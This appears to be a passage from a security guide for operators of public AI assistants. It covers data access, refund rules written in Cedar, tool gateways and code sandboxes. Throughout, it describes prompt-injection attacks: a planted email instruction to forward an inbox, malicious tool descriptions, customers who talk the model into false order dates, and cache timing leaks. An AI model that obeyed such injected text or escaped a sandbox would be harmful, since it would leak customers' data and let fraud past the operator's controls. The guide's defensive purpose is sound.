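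Microsoft's data-governance product, Purview, looks for overshared files. By default, it assesses an organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites each week, so it could miss a forgotten site with old salary files. Purview also lets companies label sensitive files and restrict what Copilot does with them. Restrictions that depend on labels don't protect unlabelled files, and Cyera found no label on 97% of the sensitive data it examined.

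Azure returns documents open to everyone when a query carries no user token, so anonymous visitors to a public assistant would be able to see any internal file given that setting by mistake. An operator has far fewer permissions to review if it adds approved documents to a public store one at a time than if it connects its whole file system and then tries to remove what is private.

### Leaks between users through caches and memory

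Saved answers can also expose one customer's data to another, even when the original search was correct. Many operators save answers to common questions to avoid paying for the model each time. This is harmless for "How long do returns take?" But if the retailer stores the answer to "Where is my parcel?" under the text of the question alone, the next customer who asks gets the first customer's delivery details. The retailer should save only answers drawn from public material, or store each private answer under the customer's identity.

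Model providers keep a different kind of cache, in which a server can store its intermediate calculations for a piece of text and reuse them when another request begins the same way. If users share this cache, an attacker can test guesses about what others recently sent by timing the server's responses, which come sooner when a guess matches. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the MCP ecosystem, reports an experiment by Wu and colleagues that recovered large portions of other users' queries in a shared service. The survey suggests turning off cache sharing between users. An operator that rents a model usually can't do this itself, so it has to ask the provider how widely the cache is shared.

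Long-term memory, which lets an assistant recall earlier conversations, needs the same access checks as documents. Until August 2026, operators that used Amazon's AgentCore Memory had to write their own code to keep users' memories separate. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes gateway rules that can limit each user to memories stored under the identity in their token. These rules protect against a model retrieving another user's memories, but not against a developer storing lessons from all customers in one shared memory.

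Arceo and Narsing point out that conversations accumulate data, and that systems often carry it into later turns without checking permissions again. The Northgate buyer may have asked about chair prices on Friday, while she still worked there. If she reopens the chat on Monday, the contract text is still in the history, and the model can quote it without a search. On a shared computer, the next person may continue a conversation that a logged-in customer left open. The retailer should tie each history to one login, delete private tool results from it when the session ends, and fetch them again if the customer returns.

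Nobody can apply an access list to what a model learned in training. If the retailer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on old support conversations, the model may reveal names and addresses from them to anyone. Arceo and Narsing exclude this risk from their guarantees, and note that a separate model for each customer group would solve it but would be too expensive at scale. It is much cheaper to keep customer records out of the training data and let the assistant look up a customer's records when that customer asks.

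## How do gateways and policy engines check each tool call?

A customer can pass every identity check and still ask for a $900 refund on a $90 lamp, so a program has to check the amount against a rule before the refund tool runs. Many operators put this check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway consults a policy engine, software that decides from written rules whether to allow a request.

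### A refund request, step by step

Suppose the lamp arrived broken and the customer asks for her $90 back. A gateway with a full set of checks handles her request in six steps:

1. **Authentication.** The orchestrator sends the customer's access token with each request, and the gateway verifies it.
2. **Listing.** When the orchestrator asks which tools exist, the gateway returns only those this customer could use. The model receives descriptions of these tools and no others.
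3. **Evaluation.** The model outputs a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The gateway passes the customer's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to the policy engine, which allows or refuses the call.
4. **Forwarding.** The gateway sends an allowed call to the refund server, with a credential meant for that server. If the engine refuses, the refund server never receives the call, and the model gets an error that it can explain to the customer.
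5. **Response filtering.** The refund server might return the customer's internal fraud score along with the confirmation. The gateway can remove the score before the model receives the result.
6. **Logging.** The gateway records who made the call, which tool it was for, and what the engine decided.

The third step does most of the work on refunds, and it depends on somebody writing good rules.

### Two refund rules in Cedar

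AWS made a policy engine of this kind generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access decisions. In this engine, a rule can refer to a principal (who is asking), an action (the tool), a resource (the gateway) and a context, which holds the arguments of the call.

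The retailer might allow customers refunds under $200 and refuse any refund on an order more than 90 days old:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "customer" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};

forbid (
  principal,
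  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.orderAgeDays > 90
};
```

A tag is a field from the customer's token. A real rule would use the gateway's full AWS address instead of "shop-gateway". The amounts here are whole dollars because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. A real shop would count in cents or use Cedar's decimal type, which AWS's *Limitations* recommends for fractions.

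To decide a request, the engine looks for rules that match it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the two principles that settle the outcome. A request that matches no permit rule fails (default deny), and a request that matches any forbid rule fails even if a permit rule also matches. Three requests from logged-in customers come out as follows:

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
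|---|---|---|---|
| $90 back, order 12 days old | Matches | Doesn't match | Allowed |
| $90 back, order 140 days old | Matches | Matches | Refused, because forbid overrides permit |
| $900 back, order 12 days old | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refused, because nothing permits it |

Under default deny, the engine refuses every call that no rule permits, so a newly connected tool can't be used until someone writes a rule for it. Forbid rules override permit rules, so a permit rule that the retailer adds later can't lift an existing restriction. If the marketing team adds a rule permitting refunds of up to $500 for the retailer's best customers, the 90-day limit still applies to them, regardless of the order of the rules.

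To turn on these protections, the operator must select "ENFORCE" as the enforcement mode when attaching the engine to a gateway, according to AWS's setup instructions.

### Which values can a rule rely on?

If a customer asks for $150 back on her $90 lamp, both rules let the call through because $150 is under the limit. The permit rule should also compare the amount with the price she paid. The engine then needs that price, and where it comes from matters a great deal.

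AWS distinguishes values in the login token, which the model can't alter, from arguments, which the model writes. The customer's role is in the token, and the refund amount is an argument. The rule limits the real payment even if the model makes up the amount, because the refund tool pays out whatever amount is in the call.

The order's age is different, because it is a claim about the past. If the model supplies the age, a customer can insist that she bought the lamp last week. If the model accepts this, it will enter a small number and the forbid rule won't match. AWS's own example has this weakness, because it refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the call's arguments.

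The retailer can fix this by having the orchestrator look up the order and fill in its age and price, overwriting anything the model wrote. It can also omit these two arguments from the model's tool description. Passing the age as a number suits AgentCore because AWS's *Schema constraints* lists text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values as the argument types that rules can use, but not dates. The refund tool can instead check the order's age against the order database. This is just as secure, but it puts the rule in the tool's code, where the people who review the Cedar rules may not find it.

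Cedar's validator rejects a rule that reads an optional argument without first checking that it is present. If the age were optional, the developer would have to write "if there is an age, and it is over 90, forbid", and the rule would not block a call that left the age out. The retailer should therefore make the age a required argument.

An example in AWS's documentation permits refunds under $500 for a user named "refund-agent". The name suggests a service account. If so, another component has to check who owns the order. Rules can also depend on the time, as examples in AWS's *Policy authoring guide* show, and the model doesn't control the gateway's clock either.

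### Hiding tools that the engine would always refuse

When the orchestrator requests the list of tools from AgentCore, the gateway has the token but no arguments, so it evaluates the rules as far as it can, which is called partial evaluation. If the token's role is "supplier", the permit rule for refunds can't match for any amount, so the gateway leaves the refund tool off the list. If the role is "customer", the rule could match, depending on the amount, so the tool stays on the list.

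A shorter tool list saves the model from trying calls that would fail, as in Uppala's experiment. The gateway still has to check each call, because hiding a tool doesn't disable it.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which makes it less flexible than an ordinary programming language. In return, software can check a Cedar rule against every possible request, while ordinary testing covers only the requests somebody thought to try. Cedar Analysis does this by translating the rules into mathematical formulas and giving them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can show that a permit rule is empty because no request satisfies it, or too broad because every request does.

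AWS gives an example of each kind of fault:

| Fault | AWS's example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | Permits refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum | Nobody gets a refund, because the author wrote "and" for "or" |
| Over-broad rule | Permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is Platinum | Everybody gets the discount |
| Conflict | Permits Gold refunds under $100, but forbids Gold and Platinum refunds under $500 | The permit rule never has any effect |
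| Unintended change | Used to exclude limited editions from a discount, now excludes them only in orders above 200 units | An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount |

The last one is easy to misjudge by eye because adding a condition made the rule looser. The condition was added to the rule's exception, so the exception covers fewer cases and the rule permits more. Cedar Analysis labels the new version "more permissive".

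AgentCore runs the analysis on each new rule together with all existing rules. It also compares the rule with the tools behind the gateway, and AWS's *Policy create and update* shows it rejecting a rule for a tool that doesn't exist. In the strictest mode, which suits a public assistant's refund rules, any finding blocks the new rule. Operators can turn off this blocking. A tutorial from the consultancy Classmethod, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, deploys a rule with the setting "IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS".

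The analysis cannot detect that somebody typed $2,000 when the retailer meant $200, because both rules are consistent and neither is empty or unlimited.

### Filtering what comes back

AgentCore is weaker at filtering responses. Only rules that call a guardrail, the statistical screen Amazon sells, can read a tool's output, so a plain Cedar rule can't remove the fraud score from the refund server's reply.

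Millstone and colleagues measured how much such filtering adds by testing Claude Sonnet with progressively stronger controls. Every task gave the model a chance to expose protected data or make a forbidden change. Controls on whole calls and records prevented these violations in only 46.7% of trials, because a record that the agent was allowed to read could still contain a secret field. Removing protected fields raised the figure to 69.4%. Masking other fields and guarding what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets inside free text raised it to 100%. Most of these tasks were designed so that a control had to intervene, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary traffic.

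The same study tried a second model that reviewed the agent's messages and replaced unsafe ones. With this reviewer, 58.6% of trials still failed, mostly because the agent had received the data or made the change before the review.

A gateway can reliably remove a field only if it has a description of the fields a tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output. The retailer wrote its own order and refund tools, so it can add the declaration in an afternoon. For someone else's server, it would have to write the description itself and keep it up to date.

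### Open-source gateways and engines

Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine with its own language, Rego. It can apply rules to any structured data a program passes to it, so a developer could write the two refund rules in Rego as well.

The MCP gateway from the open-source Kuadrant project includes Open Policy Agent and is built on Envoy, a widely used program for routing network traffic. Red Hat, which develops the gateway, described its checks in December 2025. When an agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway verifies the user's token, and a few lines of Rego select the tools that the token's roles allow. The gateway puts their names in a signed list that is valid for five minutes. The component that answers the agent verifies the signature and returns only the listed tools.

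When the agent calls a tool, the gateway carries out a token exchange, checks that the user's roles include this tool, and forwards the call with the new token.

Red Hat's published rules check only the tool's name, not its arguments, so a customer with the refund role could request $9 or $9,000 and the gateway would treat both the same. To limit the amount, the retailer would have to pass the arguments to the policy engine and write its own rule for them, or leave the limit to the refund server. Red Hat sells the gateway as part of its Connectivity Link product but still labels it a technology preview.

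Docker's open-source MCP gateway can run MCP servers in containers, which separate a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine. This makes the gateway more useful for limiting what a faulty or malicious server can do than for applying business rules, such as who qualifies for a refund.

An operator can also check calls without a separate gateway. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes Cedar rules inside Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. The rules can depend on the tool's arguments, the user's role, the time of day and the number of calls so far. If the software can't identify the user, it blocks every tool. Building the rules into the agent makes sense for a small company with one assistant, but a company with ten assistants would have to keep ten copies of the rules in sync.

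### Commercial gateways

Kong, which sells software for managing web interfaces, added tool-level permissions to its AI gateway in January 2026. An administrator lists which groups of users may call each tool, and the gateway filters the tool list to match. In Kong's example, which has no rules about tool arguments, developers can look up flights but not book or cancel them. Kong describes the setup as default deny, but the default rule in the example names only the developers' group, so an operator who copies it should test what a user outside that group can do.

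The *Permit MCP Gateway overview* describes how Permit.io's gateway gives each tool a trust level when an administrator connects an MCP server. The level is low for reading, medium for writing and high for destructive actions. Each user then approves a level for their agent, up to a maximum set by the administrator. The administrator can also require human approval for chosen tools, or switch on a model that judges each call. A refund tool would have the same trust level whatever the amount. People must sign in before an agent can reach any server, so the retailer's anonymous visitors would need another route to the help pages. The gateway fits better if the retailer opens its order server to customers' own AI assistants.

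| Gateway | What the documented rules check | Identity | Hosting | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | Tool, arguments, token fields, time | OAuth token or AWS identity | AWS's cloud | Paid service; the Cedar language is open source |
| Kong AI Gateway | Tool and user group | OAuth token, matched to Kong's user groups | Operator's own servers or Kong's cloud | Commercial |
| Permit MCP Gateway | Tool, trust level, person and agent | Sign-in at the gateway, including company logins | Permit.io's cloud, the operator's cloud, or fully on the operator's premises | Commercial |
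| Kuadrant MCP gateway | Tool and the roles in the token | OAuth token | Operator's own servers | Open source; Red Hat offers a packaged version |

For the retailer, the second column matters most. Only AgentCore's documentation shows a refund limit as an ordinary rule. With the Kuadrant gateway, the retailer could write such a rule itself in Rego. With any of the gateways, the refund server can enforce the limit instead, which is just as secure if the developer remembers to do it. AgentCore ties the retailer to one cloud provider, although the Cedar rules would work elsewhere with some names changed. AWS now also supports Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, can take earlier calls in the session into account.

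### Rules that change with the task

Fixed rules suit the retailer's assistant because it does only a few tasks. A personal assistant's permissions have to change with each request, so researchers have tried to generate the rules automatically.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules for each task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules that also allow the agent to read emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose allowing forwarding, a solver detects that the new rules permit something the old ones did not, and the change needs approval. Changes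 that only remove permissions take effect automatically.

In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, this approach cut the rate of successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, without later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules and each expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. In a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

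*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct rules, and because a planted instruction may lead the system to relax those rules. The solver guards against the second problem only if somebody reviews the expansions, and nobody did in most of the tests.

This approach has a more basic problem for public assistants, because Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest and that only the retrieved text is dangerous. When a fraudster writes to the retailer's assistant, the request itself is dangerous, and a model that writes rules to suit it would permit the fraud. Progent supports fixed rules that take priority over generated ones, but the retailer would have to put its refund limits in those fixed rules, and the generated rules would then add little.

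Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead vary which tools the model can see. Their software plans a route to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tool on that route. A risky tool also stays hidden until a trusted step has supplied the authorisation for it, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. Each route has a score, and the lowest wins:

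score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A route's score is its number of steps plus λ times the total risk of its tools, where low-risk tools count 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The operator chooses λ, and the software takes the route with the lower score. For example, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ and a route of three low-risk steps scores 3, so the software takes the low-risk route whenever λ is above 0.5.

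The researchers tested seven models with 240 attacks each. The models made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks when the software planned a route but ignored risk, and in none when it applied the risk rules. All seven models had the same rates because the dangerous tool was visible in exactly a quarter of the tests and the test software pushed the models to choose a tool. The result therefore confirms that the filter worked as designed but provides almost no evidence about the models. In a separate run with a scripted agent, setting λ too low made the software block half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

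The method doesn't cover bad arguments to a tool that is already visible, and it fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. The retailer could still use the idea with little effort by showing the refund tool only after the orchestrator has found a delivered order that belongs to the customer.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules, a model's judgement and human review in one free package. A developer adds about ten lines of code to an existing agent, and a central server checks each call. The rules can refer to arguments, destination addresses and earlier calls, and administrators can set them by filling in forms instead of writing code. The researchers report no test results, so the argument for using AgentGuard is its convenience.

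### Who writes the rules, and how often are they wrong?

All of these systems enforce rules as written, and people often write access rules badly. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 software projects from GitHub that used Cedar, Rego or a third language, OpenFGA. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed the official validator for their language. Some of these faults, such as outdated syntax, may be harmless, and some of the projects may not be in use. But the validators check only whether a policy is well formed, so they would not catch a wrong refund limit.

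AWS lets operators describe a rule in plain English and have a model translate it into Cedar. The validator and Cedar Analysis then check the draft and send errors back for correction. AWS writes that this loop "significantly improves" accuracy but gives no figures.

Independent figures show why the checks are not enough. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave two leading models 375 written requirements and one attempt to turn each into a Cedar policy. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's were fully correct. One requirement allowed finance managers to issue payments only in business hours, and only for approved invoices unless the request came from the company's network. A natural way to write this is to make the network exception a separate rule, but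 that rule would also let managers on the network issue payments outside business hours. The requirements combined several conditions and exceptions, so a model would probably do much better on the retailer's two refund rules, but it would do worse as the retailer added exceptions.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) first has a reviewer, either a person or another model, approve each requirement as a small separate statement. Software turns these statements into requests that the policy must allow and limits that it must not exceed. The model then writes the policy, and a solver returns a counterexample whenever the draft breaks one of these conditions. On 200 test cases, the result was equivalent to the reference policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

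The retailer can do a simple version by hand. Before anyone writes Cedar, the person responsible for refunds lists a dozen requests and the right answer for each, including borderline ones such as exactly $200 or exactly 90 days. If a human or model changes the rules later, the new rules have to give the same answers. This exercise would also have exposed the $150 refund on a $90 lamp.

Who may change the rules also matters. In the system that Millstone and colleagues built, the data's owner sets the maximum permissions, and agent developers can only reduce them. With this arrangement, the retailer's finance team could set a refund limit that developers could not raise.

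### What a gateway can't check

A gateway controls only the calls that reach it. If the refund server also accepts direct connections, anyone with its address and a valid credential can bypass the gateway's rules. The retailer should configure the server to accept calls only from the gateway. Permit.io's gateway attaches a short-lived signed token to each call for this purpose, but the server has to verify it. Tools that a model provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, don't pass through the operator's gateway.

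Tool descriptions are another weak point, because the model reads them as part of its input. A malicious or compromised MCP server can put instructions in them, such as telling the model to include the customer's address in every search. The gateway will let the search through if the rules permit that tool and don't restrict the text of the query. Descriptions and names can also mislead the gateway's setup. Permit.io's software assigns default trust levels based on tool names, so a tool that deletes records but has a harmless-sounding name could start with a low level. An administrator should review each tool before connecting it, and again whenever its description changes. Permit.io's gateway can restrict people to servers that an administrator has imported, but according to its documentation, a new host allows other servers by default, and this setting can't be turned off once it is on.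 The retailer would need to decide whether to allow other servers when it creates the host.

Rules about arguments work well for a number or a fixed set of choices, and poorly for free text. Cedar can compare text with a simple pattern in which an asterisk stands for anything. A rule that the recipient of an email must match "*@shop.example" therefore also allows "thief@evil.example, help@shop.example". If the email tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, the thief gets a copy. The retailer can avoid this by making the tool take a customer number instead of an address, or by replacing a general email tool with one that sends only delivery updates.

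The code tool can't be narrowed this way. Its only argument is a program, and a rule that searches the text for forbidden commands will miss any that the program assembles as it runs.

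## How is code that the model runs isolated?

The retailer can't tell from a program's text what the program will do, so it has to limit what the program can reach while running. A sandbox sets those limits. If the sandbox holds one customer's spreadsheet and nothing else, a malicious program inside it can steal or damage only that spreadsheet.

Some requests are much easier to answer with code. If a business customer uploads a list of 400 purchases and asks which she can still return, a short program checks the dates more reliably than a model reading the list. *Use Cases*, a page from the developers of Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, also lists analytics and agents that operate web browsers or other graphical programs.

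Prompt injection can influence the code that the model writes, so the retailer should treat that code as if an attacker had written it. Uploaded files are also a risk because the software that opens them may have flaws. If the tool is only needed to calculate partial refunds with tax, the retailer can write a function for that itself and leave out the code tool.

### Opening a file at four levels of isolation

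The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the machine's files, memory and network connections. Other programs use these through requests to the kernel called system calls. If the retailer has left a file of customer addresses on the machine and the model's program tries to open it, the result depends on which kernel receives the call and what that kernel can access.

The lightest method runs the program as an ordinary process and blocks some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls a process can make, Landlock limits which files it can use, and bubblewrap starts a program with only chosen folders visible to it. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. When the program tries to open the address file, the machine's own kernel handles the call and returns an error because the file is outside the permitted folders. This method doesn't start a second system, and Anthropic's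 *Securely deploying AI agents* rates its overhead as very low.

However, the program still directly calls the kernel that is supposed to contain it, so a flaw in a permitted system call may let the program take over the whole machine. According to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, these filters must be carefully tailored to each program, because a filter general enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed.

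Containers combine several of these kernel features. Each container has its own view of files, processes and network, plus limits on memory and processor time. When the program tries to open the address file, the kernel looks in the container's own files and doesn't find it. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could expose the other containers.

A stricter filter on system calls makes this less likely but can stop software from working. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks only about 44 system calls by default. Anthropic's guide shows a stricter setup with no network, a read-only disk, temporary folders that disappear when the container stops, and caps on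 memory and the number of processes. A refund calculation should run under all these limits without changes.

gVisor instead puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. gVisor intercepts the call to open the address file, and the Sentry looks for the file among those the operator has made available. A helper process called the Gofer controls access to files on the host. In the stricter configuration that gVisor's *Security Model* describes, the Sentry can't open host files itself and has to get each one from the Gofer. Edera, which sells a competing product, explains that current versions default to a faster arrangement in which the Gofer hands over a starting point and the Sentry opens files from there.

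Some system calls never reach the host. For example, if the program requests its own process number, the Sentry returns it from its own table. To break out, an attacker needs one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. According to Anthropic's guide, pure computation still runs at about full speed, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A program that needs a Linux feature the Sentry lacks won't work.

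A microVM goes further by giving each sandbox its own complete kernel, separated from the host by features of the processor. Firecracker, which AWS built for its Lambda service, is the best-documented example. The call to open the address file goes to the guest kernel inside the microVM, which searches its own virtual disk and finds nothing. If the file were there, the guest kernel would request blocks of data from the virtual disk, and the Firecracker process would fetch them from the host. Agache and colleagues chose to pass blocks instead of files because file systems are large and complicated, and passing blocks keeps that substantial part of the host's kernel out of the program's reach.

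A flaw in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of the microVM but not the host. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in Firecracker or in the host's virtualization code. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose software it replaced. It runs in a restricted process that can make only 24 kinds of system call and issue only approved device commands. Kata Containers, another open-source project, also gives each sandbox its own kernel but works with ordinary container tools.

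| Method | Kernel that receives the program's calls | What a flaw in that kernel exposes | Start-up | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's | The whole machine | Almost none | Almost none |
| Container | The host's | The whole machine, including other containers | About 0.1 to 0.4 seconds more than without a container | Low |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, which can make only a few kinds of request to the host | Mostly the time Docker takes | Small and mostly fixed |
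| Firecracker microVM | The guest's own | The microVM | Under 0.125 seconds | Under 5 MB |

The start-up times come from different machines and programs, so they aren't evidence that a microVM starts faster than a container. The container figure comes from *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), which timed five tool servers with and without a container on two computers. The gVisor entries are from gVisor's *Performance Guide*, which mostly tests an older, slower way of intercepting system calls. The Firecracker figures are AWS's own, for a minimal guest system.

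Anthropic's guide rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" with correct setup, so the table is not a ranking with microVMs at the top. Anthropic and the gVisor project both warn that a virtual machine is only as safe as the software that runs it and imitates its hardware. None of the methods fully prevents side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's data from traces such as the timing of a shared processor. Among other precautions, AWS turns off a processor feature that lets two programs share a core.

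Either gVisor or a microVM is a sensible choice for a public code tool. A plain container is hard to justify when strangers can influence the code and several customers' programs run on one machine. It is easier to justify if the container has its own virtual machine, which provides a stronger boundary than the container does.

All four methods protect what is outside the sandbox, but not a database password or another customer's file that the operator has put inside it.

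### Which customers share a sandbox?

A strong boundary around a sandbox doesn't protect customers from each other if they use the same sandbox in turn. Agache and colleagues explain that each AWS Lambda microVM serves only one function, but can handle many calls to that function before AWS recycles it, within 12 hours. In their example, a function adds one to a stored number, and the number keeps rising from call to call because the process stays alive.

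AWS's customer is the company that wrote the function. If the retailer ran its code tool as an ordinary Lambda function, AWS would keep the retailer's code apart from other companies' code, but one shopper's program could run in the same microVM as the previous shopper's. That program might read a spreadsheet left there, or alter a software library that the next shopper's program loads. The shared environment in Google's Dialogflow caused a similar problem between chatbots.

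The safest rule is to use a new sandbox for every call and destroy it afterwards. This works for a refund calculation, but the customer with 400 purchases may ask five questions about the same file, and the orchestrator would have to copy the file into a new sandbox each time. Using one sandbox per session avoids the repeated copying, but a malicious program can then affect later calls in that customer's session, though not other customers' calls.

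The orchestrator should choose the sandbox based on the visitor's session, for the same reason that it attaches the login token itself. If the model supplied the sandbox's name as an argument, a visitor could try to prompt the model to use someone else's sandbox.

Separate tools may also need separate sandboxes within one session. If the assistant browses the web in the same sandbox that holds a customer's spreadsheet, a malicious page that exploits the browser can read the spreadsheet. Running the browser in its own sandbox prevents this, although the model could still copy data between the two sandboxes in its tool calls.

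### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

A new sandbox for each session means starting a great many of them, and customers notice the wait. Kubernetes (2026) puts the delay for a new pod, its basic unit for running containers, at about a second. The project's open-source Agent Sandbox removes most of this delay by starting sandboxes in advance. The retailer could use it as follows:

1. An administrator writes a template that specifies the software, the isolation method and the network rules.
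2. Agent Sandbox starts a number of sandboxes from the template and keeps them ready in a warm pool.
3. When a customer's request first needs code, the orchestrator submits a claim and receives a sandbox from the pool. Agent Sandbox then starts another to keep the pool full.
4. The orchestrator sends the model's program to the sandbox and returns the output to the model.
5. When the session ends, the orchestrator deletes the sandbox.

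Agache and colleagues' rule for sizing such a pool also applies here. The average number of spare sandboxes needed is the rate at which customers claim them multiplied by the time it takes to start one. At eight claims a second, a one-second start requires eight spares and a 125-millisecond start requires one. A million conversations a month is about 0.4 a second, so even if every one of them ran code, the retailer would need less than one spare on average, and a handful should cover its busy hours.

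Agent Sandbox starts and stops sandboxes but leaves isolation to other software. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project's overview, names gVisor and Kata Containers, and the template determines which one a sandbox uses. An operator can therefore change the isolation method without rewriting the orchestrator. But Kubernetes' *Documentation* confirms that standard containers also work, so an operator who doesn't choose an isolation method may be running strangers' code on a shared kernel. The project publishes an example rule that rejects any sandbox whose template doesn't name an isolation method, and a hardened template that uses gVisor and blocks all outgoing traffic except DNS lookups.

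Some features that suit a personal agent are risky for a public one. A sandbox can have storage that survives restarts, and it can pause when idle and resume later with its files intact, which is convenient for a developer who returns to the same project every morning. A shop's sandbox should instead shut down at a fixed time, to limit how long a customer's data remains if the orchestrator crashes before deleting the sandbox. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) lists a fixed shutdown time among the project's features.

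### Renting a sandbox

An operator that doesn't want to run its own machines can rent sandboxes. Google made a managed version of Agent Sandbox generally available on 20 May 2026. Google reports that it can provide 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster of machines, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*), though few shops would need that rate. The default network setting matters more to the retailer. Google Cloud blocks a sandbox's connections unless the template allows them. According to its documentation, the system may meet a request for a sandbox by reusing an existing one, so the retailer should confirm that a sandbox one customer has used never goes to another.

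Specialist companies such as E2B, Modal, Daytona and Cloudflare also rent out sandboxes. E2B is built on Firecracker and Modal on gVisor, so both put a second kernel between the program and the host. The retailer should check how long each service's sandboxes last, whether their files survive a pause, and whether they can reach the internet by default. It can test internet access in a minute by running a program that tries to fetch a web page.

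Model providers also offer sandboxes, but operators who use them don't choose how the code is isolated. Anthropic runs code for its chat service, claude.ai, in gVisor containers, and gVisor also secures Google's Gemini, as InfoQ (2026) reports. This is reassuring about gVisor itself but gives little information about how each company has set it up. In a post also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) complained that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic's account of its own products as an exception.

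### Why three Claude products use different sandboxes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) compares a hosted chat service, a coding tool and a desktop agent. The three run similar models but differ in what needs protecting and in how well the user can supervise.

| Product | Where the code runs | Isolation | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files that last for one session |
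| Claude Code | The developer's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Can read files and write in the project folder; network off by default |
| Claude Cowork | The office worker's computer | Full virtual machine | The folders the user has shared |

On claude.ai, the model's code runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's computer, so Anthropic has to protect those servers and keep each user's data safe from other users. The retailer is in the same position with its code tool, so this design suits it too.

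Claude Code has to work with the files and programs already on a developer's computer, so running it in a sealed container elsewhere would defeat its purpose. At first it asked the developer to approve each change, command or network connection. Developers approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests increased. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can work without asking. Its *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in internal use.

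The 84% figure measures interruptions. It shows that most of what the agent did fitted within the sandbox's limits, so the limits were practical. It does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully. According to the same post, the sandbox restricts both file and network access because an agent with free network access could send out a developer's secret keys, and one with free file access could change the system to escape the sandbox.

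Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't judge whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore put Cowork's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user shares, with a choice of read-only access, full access, or permission to write but not delete.

At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user got no response. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only the code that the model runs inside, so the agent can now explain the error. The retailer should divide its assistant in the same way, with the orchestrator and its credentials outside the sandbox and only the model's code inside.

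Docker has a product that runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer. The agent has full administrator rights inside the microVM but can see only what the developer shares. By default it edits the shared project folder directly, so it can still ruin the project. The developer can share the folder as read-only instead and let the agent work on a copy.

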